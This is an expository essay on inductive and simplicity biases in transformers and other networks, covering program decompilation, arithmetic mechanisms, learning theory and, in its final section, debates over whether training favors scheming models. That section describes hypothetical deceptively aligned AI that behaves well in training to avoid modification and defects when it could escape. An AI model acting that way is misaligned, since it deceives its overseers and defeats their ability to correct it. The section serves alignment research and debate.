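Comparing networks trained on the same task is more informative, because differences in task difficulty can't explain the result. Two networks with two layers each learned to reverse a string of distinct tokens, and neither made errors at the training lengths. The network with one attention head per layer scored 99.2% on the longest inputs, and a program was recovered from it. The network with four heads per layer scored 0% on the longest inputs, and no program was recovered from it.

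The nine programs recovered for formal languages are a weaker result than they first appear. Three of them don't use attention. For strings that repeat "10", for example, the program is just a table of which token can follow which. Another five networks generalized but could not be decompiled. One of these was trained on flip-flop, which has no C-RASP program, so the failure to decompile it is consistent with the theory. That network may have appeared to generalize only because the test inputs were too easy to expose its errors.

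Another of the five was trained on brackets nested at most three deep. Changing the four in the program above to a three gives a short program for this task, so either this network did something more complicated or the method missed its program. The method only works if layer normalization can divide by a constant instead of by the standard deviation of the current numbers, which wasn't true of this network. The same requirement rules out any network that depends on layer normalization to magnify small differences, as Hahn and Rofin's theory suggests a network might do for parity. Failure to decompile is therefore weak evidence that a network contains no short program.

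The test is also harder for networks that don't generalize, because a program has to match their errors on long inputs, and those errors may follow no simple rule. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths and poor on the longest inputs. When the programs only had to match at the training lengths, three of the six became decompilable. So a network can contain a short program for its training inputs and still fail on longer ones.

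### Does training select the shortest program?

Zhou and colleagues' toy model implies that training selects the shortest program that fits the data, which is a stronger claim than that some networks contain short programs. The main results, however, describe the best networks rather than typical ones, because for each task the researchers trained networks with many combinations of size and training settings and kept the one that generalized best. A second experiment gives a better idea of how often short programs arise. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten networks of the same design from different random starting weights.

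| Task | Generalized (of 10) | Decompiled (of 10) | Different programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs of tokens | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copy in reverse, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved most-frequent-bit problems | 0 | 2 | 2 |

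On the simplest tasks, training led to the same program every time, as expected under a strong simplicity prior. A short program for counting exists, but only one network in ten yielded one. The networks had the same design and task, so the starting weights had a large effect on which solution they learned.

Further training can also make a program more complicated. The researchers decompiled one network at two stages of training on copying sequences without repeated pairs. After 3,300 steps, it matched the current token and the previous one separately and added the results. By the end of training, it used a variable with an entry for every possible combination of three tokens, although it performed no better on long inputs. A steady pressure toward simplicity should have made the program simpler instead.

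Both versions of that program have nine lines, so line count doesn't reflect the difference between them. A single D-RASP line can contain a table with thousands of numbers or an arbitrary function. The researchers replaced only 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of feed-forward operations with named operations from their library. Two programs fell below the 90% standard at that last step, to 80% and 86%. "Short" here means that few connections in the network matter, which isn't the same as a short description in bits.

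A recovered program may not be the only good description of a network either. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) cite earlier work showing that one algorithm can correspond to many circuits (parts of a network that perform a task) and one circuit to many algorithms. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and built 100 networks from each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it was almost impossible to tell from a network's accuracy which program it ran.

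Even so, the decompiled programs are better evidence than behavior alone, because the researchers used ordinary trained networks and intervened on them to test which connections mattered. *Learning Transformer Programs* and later work such as *Weights to Code* (2026) extracted programs from transformers built to be readable, and those programs can't show what ordinary training produces.

### Arithmetic in language models

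*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined arithmetic in four language models, which learn many tasks at once from varied text. The largest had 70 billion parameters. The paper concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of partial rules that each narrow down the answer. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama-3-8B becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or the size of one of the numbers. Many such rules each add a little to the score of 158, though none identifies it alone.

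In the middle and late layers of Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons matched to one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that fit that type, and by less on other problems.

They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. Heuristics already explained most of its arithmetic after 23,000 steps, when it first did arithmetic well. Heuristics still explained most of it after 143,000 steps, so further training had not replaced them with a compact algorithm.

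Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They propose that the models add by combining rotations around circles, a method known as the Clock algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time, respectively. The models represent a number by its positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line that tracks its size. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle that repeats every 10, so that position gives the last digit. Adding 5 rotates the position from 7 to 2, as a clock hand moves past twelve.

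To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's internal representation of a number with the version their formula gives. At the best layer, this had about 86% of the effect of inserting the real representation. A similar formula for the most important neurons preserved about 75% of performance. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, which is the core of the algorithm. They also say the Clock may be one of several methods the models use.

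The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different scales. A neuron that responds to one position on the circle of five will be active for every result that leaves, say, a remainder of 4 when divided by five, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly suggests that some heuristic neurons are fragments of circuits that handle one digit at a time, but its evidence comes from a small exploratory analysis. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the question as still open.

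Models seem to reuse some of the same neurons for arithmetic in different formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. A small set of neurons mattered in all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in code or words but failed on the same problem in symbols, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of failures on addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% on multiplication, while copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The result suggests that the model handles arithmetic more compactly than it would with a separate mechanism for each format. But the shared neurons come late in the network and help choose the answer, so copying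 their activity may just have copied the answer. Also, only 30.6% of them fit exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats.

None of this directly contradicts the evidence from small networks. In the arithmetic studies each number was a single token, so the problems were limited in number and fixed in size, and the models could solve them without a method that works at every length. Nikankin and colleagues say that results might differ for models that read numbers digit by digit. A RASP program could also be short even if the network uses a bag of heuristics. Attention could bring the two numbers together, and a single elementwise line could then represent the whole calculation, whether the network carries it out with rotations or with hundreds of partial rules.

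### Language models as collections of programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues did not apply their method to language models. They think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program, because its training data include so much grammar and factual knowledge. They think it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, since researchers have found induction heads in many of them.

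Different models may contain different programs for the same task. Sun and Toneva compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sentences that require working out which of two people receives something. They scored how consistent two models' internal representations were with a shared method, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families, although both consist of transformers trained to predict text.

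A single model can also switch methods. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested 12 language models on sequences generated by hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states. No known algorithm matched the models' predictions in all 75 versions of the task, and the models' internal activity pointed to different algorithms in different versions.

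## How much of the bias comes from the transformer architecture

Recovering the programs that small transformers learn doesn't explain why training produced them. A bias toward simple procedures might be common to all neural networks, and even plain feed-forward networks, which have no attention, are strongly biased toward simple functions. Researchers need a measure of simplicity specific to transformers only if transformers' bias differs from the one other networks share.

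### Random weights already favor simple functions

In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued that neural networks generalize well because simple functions occupy a large volume of parameter space. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, developed the argument using functions that give a yes-or-no answer for every string of seven bits. There are 128 such strings, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and about 3 × 10³⁸ lists are possible. They drew random weights 100 million times for a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, and recorded which function resulted. They approximated Kolmogorov complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is low when a list has repeated patterns that a compression program can exploit.

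The probability P(f) of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity K(f):

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here a and b are constants. This resembles Solomonoff's weighting of programs. How fast the probability falls matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each function's probability falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

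To test whether this bias affects what networks learn, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing larger starting weights. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that most random networks computed one. The researchers then trained networks with the stronger and weaker biases on half of the 128 inputs. The networks with the stronger bias made significantly fewer errors on the other half when the correct function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. The researchers could also predict the complexity of the learned functions by combining the probabilities under random weights with how well functions of each complexity fit the training data.

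The formula gives only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a function with a short description can still be rare. For example, parity on five bits was rarer among random transformers than among random LSTMs. The general theory therefore allows for differences between architectures. Mingard and colleagues also think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the bias already present in random weights.

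Sterkenburg and colleagues consider this work, like several other explanations of generalization, incomplete. They know of theorems that connect good generalization to choosing from a limited class of functions, but of none that connect it to the simplicity of the single function a network ends up with. A preference for simple functions helps only if the real pattern in the data is simple by the same measure.

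### Activation functions as a cause

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) traced the shared bias to particular components, including the activation function, a fixed curve that a network applies to individual numbers between layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers gave small feed-forward networks random weights, computed their outputs on a grid of inputs, and measured how rapidly the output varied across the grid and how well it compressed. With ReLU, nearly all the networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian curves, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased.

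Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also kept complexity low. Layer normalization stopped complexity from rising with the size of the weights. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention does, raised complexity. The researchers tested this in feed-forward networks with added multiplication, not in attention itself.

They then generated sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, each with new random weights. With GPT-2's usual activation function, GELU, which is a smooth relative of ReLU, the sequences were fairly easy to compress. They became easier to compress with ReLU and harder with tanh or sine. Much of the transformer's bias toward compressible output therefore seems to come from parts it shares with other networks, which makes the bias weaker evidence of a transformer-specific prior.

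But activation functions act on each position separately, so they don't obviously explain why transformers generalize to longer strings when copying without repeated tokens but fail when tokens repeat. That difference depends on how the network finds the position to copy from.

If components determine the bias, changing them should help on tasks with complex solutions. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by having an algorithm design an activation function for each task. The algorithm repeatedly trained a feed-forward network with one function, then adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data. On image classification, the designed functions improved accuracy little, and a search that started from ReLU produced a function much like GELU.

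But when networks had to output the number of an image's category directly, instead of choosing among ten categories, the new curves clearly improved accuracy, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. New curves also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets. On some algorithmic tasks, they eliminated grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new cases.

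Complexity can't explain all of this improvement. On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned curves differed in accuracy even when their functions were equally complex. The experiments used only feed-forward networks, so we don't know how much a transformer would gain from such changes.

### Why the preferred program may not be the shortest

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more exact account of parameter volume. It describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner spreads probability over all possible weight settings and favors those that predict the data well. The theory's central idea is degeneracy, meaning that some changes to the weights have little or no effect on what the network computes.

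In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, says that if this were the only kind of degeneracy, it would be a boring technicality. The interesting kinds depend on how a network models the data, so they vary across the space of possible weights.

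The theory measures degeneracy with a number λ, called the learning coefficient. Consider all the weight settings near a solution whose error is within ε of the solution's own. As ε gets smaller, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. A smaller λ means more degeneracy. Suppose a network has a single weight w and the solution is at w = 0. If the error grows as w², the allowed range of w shrinks as the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. If the error grows as w⁴, λ is 1/4, and if w has no effect, λ is 0. When d weights all matter in the ordinary way, λ is d/2.

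After n examples, a Bayesian learner gives each of two equally accurate solutions a weight roughly proportional to n^(−λ). With a million examples, a difference of 1 in λ therefore corresponds to odds of about a million to one.

Solutions that use fewer weights have a smaller λ, which fits the usual idea that learning favors short programs. But in *Simple versus Short*, Murfet argues that length is only part of what λ measures. To make the argument, Murfet imagines a general-purpose computer that sometimes misreads the symbols of its program. The chance of misreading each symbol can vary continuously, so programs can be treated as points in a continuous space, as networks are.

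If misreading a symbol once can spoil the answer, the error grows as the square of the misreading rate, and the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If the program can recover from one misreading, the error grows as the cube or a higher power, and the symbol adds at most 1/3. The Bayesian learner will therefore prefer a program that corrects errors over one of the same length and with the same outputs that doesn't. A program can correct errors by running several times and taking a majority vote, which makes it take longer to run.

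*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) works through a small example, a machine that checks whether a string of A's and B's contains an A. For strings of one or two letters, the machine's noisy code could vary in 30 independent directions, but only four affected the error to second order. Of the other 26, 24 were changes to single entries in the code, and two were combinations of changes that cancelled each other out.

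Murfet and Troiani conclude that two algorithms can compute the same function and still receive different weights from a Bayesian learner. Lempel-Ziv complexity and sensitivity depend only on the function, so they can't capture this part of the learner's preference. The choice of language matters here too, because the calculation depends on which general-purpose machine runs the code.

It is unclear how much of this applies to gradient descent. Murfet says that researchers don't yet understand how Bayesian learning relates to the training of neural networks, and that nobody knows whether training favors error correction. One possible sign that it does is that transformers have "backup heads", attention heads that take over a job when researchers disable the heads that normally do it.

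A reader's comment on *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* raises a more basic objection to explaining deep learning in Bayesian terms. Gradient descent makes a series of local changes, so it may be a completely different learning method from selecting among random weights. For example, a Bayesian learner can work out the parity of an unknown subset of bits from the data, but gradient descent gets no useful signal. The close match that Mingard and colleagues found is evidence against this objection, but it comes from small, fully connected networks.

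### Random weights as random programs

In *Proof idea*, Lucius Bushnaq sketched how neural networks could acquire something like Solomonoff's prior without anyone building it in. A transformer that feeds its output back in as input could use a few layers to simulate a general-purpose computer with limited time and memory, and store a program for it in the remaining layers. A shorter program leaves more storage unused, and the unused weights can take many values without affecting the result. Each bit saved should therefore multiply the volume of parameter settings that implement the program by some constant factor, much as it doubles a program's weight in Solomonoff's prior.

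Murfet replied that this argument would not make λ a measure of program length. With continuous weights and a lot of data, λ is the main factor in which functions the learner favors, but simulating a computer gives only an upper bound on λ. The network may have a more degenerate way to compute the same function, for example through error correction. Bushnaq agreed that the result would be an upper bound. An upper bound isn't enough to tell which of two programs the learner favors, because the longer one may have an implementation with a lower λ that doesn't simulate a computer.

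Bushnaq's follow-up, *From SLT to AIT*, proved a more modest result. Choose any weight setting w and any tolerance ε. The total prediction error of a Bayesian learner over n examples, measured in bits, is at most

error of w + nε + log₂(volume of all settings / volume of settings that match w to within ε)

This holds even if the later examples differ greatly from the earlier ones. But it applies to any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, so it gives no reason to expect a preference for short programs.

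That would require a proof that a network predicts almost as well as a computer running random programs with limited time and memory. Bushnaq thinks this is false for neural networks in general and could not prove it for transformers. One difficulty is that even unused weights can't take just any value. A strongly negative bias can keep a storage unit switched off, but only if its incoming weights stay too small to overcome that bias. In the constructions that Bushnaq tried, each extra bit of program therefore reduced the parameter volume by more than half.

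Even a successful proof would not establish a bias specific to transformers, because Bushnaq's argument applies equally to recurrent networks and to transformers that write out intermediate steps. Under the argument, both would be biased toward programs that are short on an ordinary computer. For feed-forward networks, which can't loop, Bushnaq expects λ to depend on something more like the size of a circuit. The same presumably holds for a transformer that answers in one pass, since it can't loop either. This would fit the experiments in which writing down a running answer made parity much easier.

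### Where architectures differ

Direct comparisons show differences that a shared bias doesn't explain. In 2022 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues compared architectures on tasks from formal language theory. Recurrent networks generalized to longer strings on parity and some other regular languages where transformers failed. A recurrent network can compute parity by carrying a single bit between tokens, and the same step works for strings of any length.

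The advantage reverses on copying tasks. Samy Jelassi and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformers copy better than state space models, which resemble recurrent networks. A state space model has to fit its whole input into a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at the original string. We would not expect each architecture to do better on some kind of task if one simply had a stronger version of the same general bias.

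Still, the copying result partly reflects what a network can represent, since a fixed-size memory cannot hold an arbitrarily long string. The random-label experiment is better evidence about inductive bias, because transformers and LSTMs could both fit the labels but learned different functions.

Changing a transformer's positional encoding or adding loops also changes which tasks it generalizes on, so a simplicity prior specific to transformers would have to vary with these design details.

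### What pretraining changes

Most of these comparisons involve networks that learned a single task from scratch. A language model has learned from billions of words before it is given a new task, and this could have replaced the architecture's bias with a different one. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with two kinds of task. In retrieval, a model reads a string followed by a query token and must return the token just to the left or right of the query's earlier occurrence. If the query occurs several times, the task specifies whether to use the first or last occurrence. In copying, the model reproduces a string forward or backward, with or without repeated tokens.

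The researchers proved that direction makes no difference to whether a C-RASP program exists. Finding the last occurrence is the flip-flop problem, which has no program in either direction. They first gave the tasks, with a few examples in the prompt, to four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens.

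| Task | C-RASP program? | Prompted models, 10 to 50 tokens | Fine-tuned GPT-2, longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve next to a query that occurs once | Yes | Fairly good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
| Retrieve next to the first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Retrieve next to the last occurrence | No | Poor | Accuracy falls |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | Yes | Good forward, worse backward | Perfect |
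| Copy, repeated tokens | No | Nearly perfect forward, worse backward | Accuracy falls |

The prompted models were better at retrieving tokens to the right than to the left, and at copying forward than backward, for every model, prompt and length. Pretraining probably caused this, since predicting text constantly trains a model to retrieve what came next. Induction heads perform this retrieval, and Veitsman and colleagues also found "anti-induction heads", which retrieve the token that came before. When they disabled the induction heads, forward copying collapsed and backward copying was almost unaffected. Disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect.

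Fine-tuning strengthened whichever heads a task needed and largely removed the difference between left and right, but the difference between tasks with and without a C-RASP program remained. The proof connecting C-RASP to length generalization covers only networks with learned position codes or no position codes, but the researchers report that networks with rotary embeddings also behaved as C-RASP predicts.

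Large models copied strings with repeated tokens forward almost perfectly, so Veitsman and colleagues gave them longer passages, of about 500 tokens, to test whether the architecture's limits still applied. The models copied text from recent research papers perfectly but sometimes made mistakes on randomized filler text in imitation Latin. Almost all the mistakes began after a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the passage, where an induction head has no single position to attend to.

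Errors would be most likely at such tokens under many other copying methods too, and the researchers tested no recurrent language models for comparison. The fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence that the architecture's limits survive pretraining, although it used only one model and included only runs that fit the training data. Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether these limits matter for larger models trained on much longer inputs.

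Pretraining clearly changed which solutions were easy to reach. C-RASP programs exist for retrieval to the left whenever they exist for retrieval to the right, yet the prompted models were much better at one direction. A measure of simplicity for a pretrained model must account for the mechanisms the model already contains.

### Separating the shared bias from the specific one

The preference for compressible functions appears in feed-forward networks as well as transformers, and common components such as ReLU and residual connections explain much of it. The difficulties with parity, copying and finding the last occurrence depend on how a network moves information between positions, which RASP-L and C-RASP describe. The preference for low-sensitivity functions is only partly specific to transformers, since LSTMs show it too, though usually less strongly.

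Most of the comparisons test whether each architecture can learn a given rule. A better test of inductive bias would use training data that fit two rules equally well, each suited to a different architecture. For example, the data could be strings of a's, b's and e's, each labeled yes or no. Under the first rule, the label is yes if the string has more a's than b's, which is a single comparison in C-RASP but requires an unlimited count. Under the second, the label is yes if the last letter other than e is an a. This rule has no C-RASP program, but a recurrent network can follow it by remembering one letter. Experimenters could train both architectures only on strings for which the rules agree, then test them on strings such as "aaabe", which is a yes under the first rule and a no under the second.

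If C-RASP describes a bias specific to transformers, transformers should follow the first rule and recurrent networks the second. If a shared preference for low sensitivity matters more, both should follow the second rule, because its average sensitivity stays low as strings get longer. The experimenters would first have to check that each architecture can learn either rule on its own at the training lengths, to rule out inability as the explanation for the result. Repeating the test with different activation functions would show how much the shared components influence the choice, and running it on transformers and recurrent networks pretrained on the same text would show whether the preference remains after pretraining.

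## Arguments that simplicity decides an AI system's goals

When two rules fit the same training data, a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Several researchers have applied this reasoning to goals, and some conclude that training will favor schemers because their goals can be simpler. The researchers mostly wrote about neural networks in general rather than transformers, and they estimated the complexity of goals instead of measuring it. Each argument therefore depends on a measure of simplicity that its proponents did not fully state.

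### Hubinger's argument from the simplest goal

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared three kinds of model that would all behave perfectly in training. He assumed that the training tasks are so hard and varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want.

| Kind of model | Why it does what the developers want | What its weights must specify |
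|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | It has the developers' goal as its own | The whole of that goal |
| Corrigibly aligned | It aims to find out what they want and do it | A reliable way to identify what they want |
| Deceptively aligned (a schemer) | It has another long-term goal and behaves well so that training won't change it | Any long-term goal, however simple |

Hubinger considered two pictures of training. In one, the result depends heavily on the order in which a model learns things. In the other, which Hubinger thought slightly more likely, every training run ends at much the same simple solution. On that second picture, the argument for schemers runs as follows:

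1. Training favors the model whose algorithm has the shortest description.
2. A model consists of knowledge about the world, a procedure for planning and a goal.
3. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning procedure, so only their goals differ in length.
4. The developers' goal is complicated, but some long-term goals are very short, such as making as many paperclips as possible.
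5. Training therefore favors a schemer.

A schemer has to know what its developers want, but in Hubinger's account it doesn't have to store this as a goal. It can work out the right behavior each time from its knowledge of the world. If the developers' goal becomes more complicated, the description of an aligned model gets longer but the schemer's doesn't.

The argument is weaker when the intended goal is simple, such as predicting text. Hubinger put the chance of schemers at about 80% if the first transformative AI came from reinforcement learning (training by reward) in complex environments, and at about 30% if it came from language modeling. Hubinger asked readers not to take these numbers too seriously.

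In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk objected to the claim that the goals differ much in length. To behave well in training, a schemer has to refer to some representation of what the developers want when it plans. If that representation is already part of the model's knowledge, an aligned model can use a pointer to it as its goal, and this pointer may be no longer than a pointer to paperclips.

One answer to Kirk is that the simplest model of the world might contain little more than the laws of physics. The system would then derive concepts such as human approval while it ran, so there would be no stored concept to point to. This could be right for a learner biased toward short programs, regardless of how long they run. It fits language models poorly, because they have a fixed number of layers and seem to store many human concepts.

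So the fourth premise depends on the language, and in particular on whether a description can refer to concepts the network already has.

### Counting goals instead of measuring them

Hubinger also gave a counting version of the argument, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, and there is only one way to do that. Martin Luther follows it because he is devoted to the text, and there are several ways to do that. Blaise Pascal follows it to stay out of hell, and a person with almost any other interests could do the same, so there are far more possible people like Pascal than like Luther.

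Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version of this argument from a looser one. The strict version is:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal.
3. More of the possible high-reward models are therefore schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore produce a schemer.

Carlsmith trusts the looser version more. Its conclusion is only that we should assign substantial probability to schemers until someone gives a reason training would not produce them.

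Counting and simplicity can be the same argument in different forms. Suppose random bits fill the part of a program that determines its goal. If a bits must take particular values to produce an aligned goal, and b bits must take particular values to produce some long-term goal or other, the odds in favor of a schemer are

2⁻ᵇ / 2⁻ᵃ = 2^(a − b)

A later comment on the debate explains this by noting that "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". If the program stops after "is", whatever random bits come next in memory become the goal. Like the lengths of "help the user" and "get the rater's approval", a and b depend on the language, so counting still requires choosing a language.

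### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorizes its training data can do anything on new inputs. There are more ways to memorize, so by this argument training should produce networks that memorize.

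Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. The number of functions that fit those problems has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions get nearly every other problem wrong. The network still learned to solve new problems.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why they generalize. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail in this way. These networks did little better than chance on new cases, though their weights were often close to those of networks that generalized. Ordinary training passed through the same region of weights and ended at a network with 98.5% accuracy on new cases.

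Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favor some. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on it) is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Similarly, counting goals, counting programs and counting weight settings can give different probabilities of a schemer.

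A commenter objected that aligned goals would have a tiny share under almost any reasonable way of dividing the possibilities. The author answered with an analogy. Very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal smarter than a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily because it selects for them. The author accepts that counting possibilities provides some evidence but thinks it deserves less weight the further the method of counting is from how training works.

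### Hubinger's reply about priors

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted ways of implementing a function, weighted by a prior, rather than functions. Suppose the training data are points on a straight line. Only one function is that line, but a huge number of programs compute it, because anyone can add meaningless bits to a short program without changing what it does. A program that memorizes every point uses most of its bits to store the values, so it has fewer to spare. The weighted count therefore favors the line and correctly predicts that the learner will generalize.

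This answers the comparison with overfitting, but it also changes the original argument, because the number of possible schemers no longer matters by itself. A few goals with high prior probability can outweigh many with low probability. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, pointed out that it makes no sense to claim there is only one fully aligned model if one is counting weight settings, since a great many settings would compute the same thing. Hubinger said the talk had simplified the argument for its audience.

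In a different reply, Carlsmith argued that networks' ability to generalize shows that training strongly favors some solutions over others, but not whether it favors schemers. In his analogy, a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know only that Bob ate out on Saturday, a Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. You then learn that Bob plays golf, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. This shows that Bob has preferences, but it tells you little about his taste in food.

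This reply seems right to me as far as the overfitting evidence goes, because a schemer would generalize well on ordinary tests too.

A schemer would know what its developers wanted and would do it whenever it thought it was still being trained or tested. High accuracy on new inputs rules out memorization, but it can't distinguish a schemer from an aligned model.

### Whether program length applies to networks

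Belrose's more basic objection to Hubinger's formalism was that Solomonoff's prior and similar priors over programs don't apply to neural networks. Belrose argued that training adjusts the weights of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching through programs of different lengths.

Hubinger answered that the formalism is easy to restrict to algorithms of a fixed size. Hubinger was also willing to count weight settings directly, but didn't think anyone understood them well enough to do it effectively. Belrose said that a correct calculation would use the actual distribution of starting weights, and that this would no longer be a counting argument. So the two sides largely agree about what to calculate, but neither has calculated it for goals.

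A network of fixed size can still favor simple solutions, since the random networks of Mingard and colleagues had a fixed size and favored simple functions. But this kind of simplicity need not match program length on an ordinary computer, which is the measure the argument about paperclips seems to rely on. Fixed running time also matters, because a schemer has to derive its behavior from a distant goal within the available layers or in written reasoning.

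Belrose and Pope also argue that a goal need not be a separate part of a network. In their view, a model learns many habits that apply in different situations, and people describe the resulting behavior as pursuing a goal. They expect training to produce specialized networks because maintaining a planning procedure that could serve any goal takes a lot of resources. If they are right, Hubinger's second premise is false, and a goal has no length separate from that of the whole network.

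Even a network with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in the way the word "goal" suggests. In one thought experiment, a hospital system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system searched through more plans, it would be more likely to find ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever. The extra search wouldn't make it blackmail the hospital into canceling surgery.

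Carlsmith answers that explicit goals do explain some human behavior. A person may buy a plane ticket because they want to go to New York and know that a ticket will get them there. If AI systems plan in a similar way, it makes sense to ask what their goals are, even if those goals aren't stored in one place.

Belrose and Pope give two reasons to think the biases of real networks work against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when a subtle cue shows that it could escape.

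But models that write out their reasoning can reason through many steps. And a schemer that misbehaved only on very rare inputs could still have low average sensitivity, as the AND of 20 bits does. These reasons don't seem strong enough to support Belrose and Pope's estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

### How much a simpler goal would save

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals but doubts that the difference is large. The size of the difference depends on what "simple" means. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, so the result depends on the language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses for the goal. This measure relates more directly to training, because a goal that needs fewer parameters leaves more of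 them available for earning reward.

Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save if it didn't have to represent honesty. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes about a million parameters on average, or one millionth of the model, so the schemer could save no more than that.

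However, a schemer would have to represent honesty anyway to behave well in training, so the argument depends on how much complexity using that concept as a goal would add. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to understand, but it isn't clear that pursuing it takes a more complex mind once someone understands both.

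Even if pointers differ in length, the difference is limited. In a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a quadrillion), each could have its own 50-bit label. If each bit takes one parameter, choosing the simplest goal instead of a typical one would save at most 50 parameters, or one 20-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

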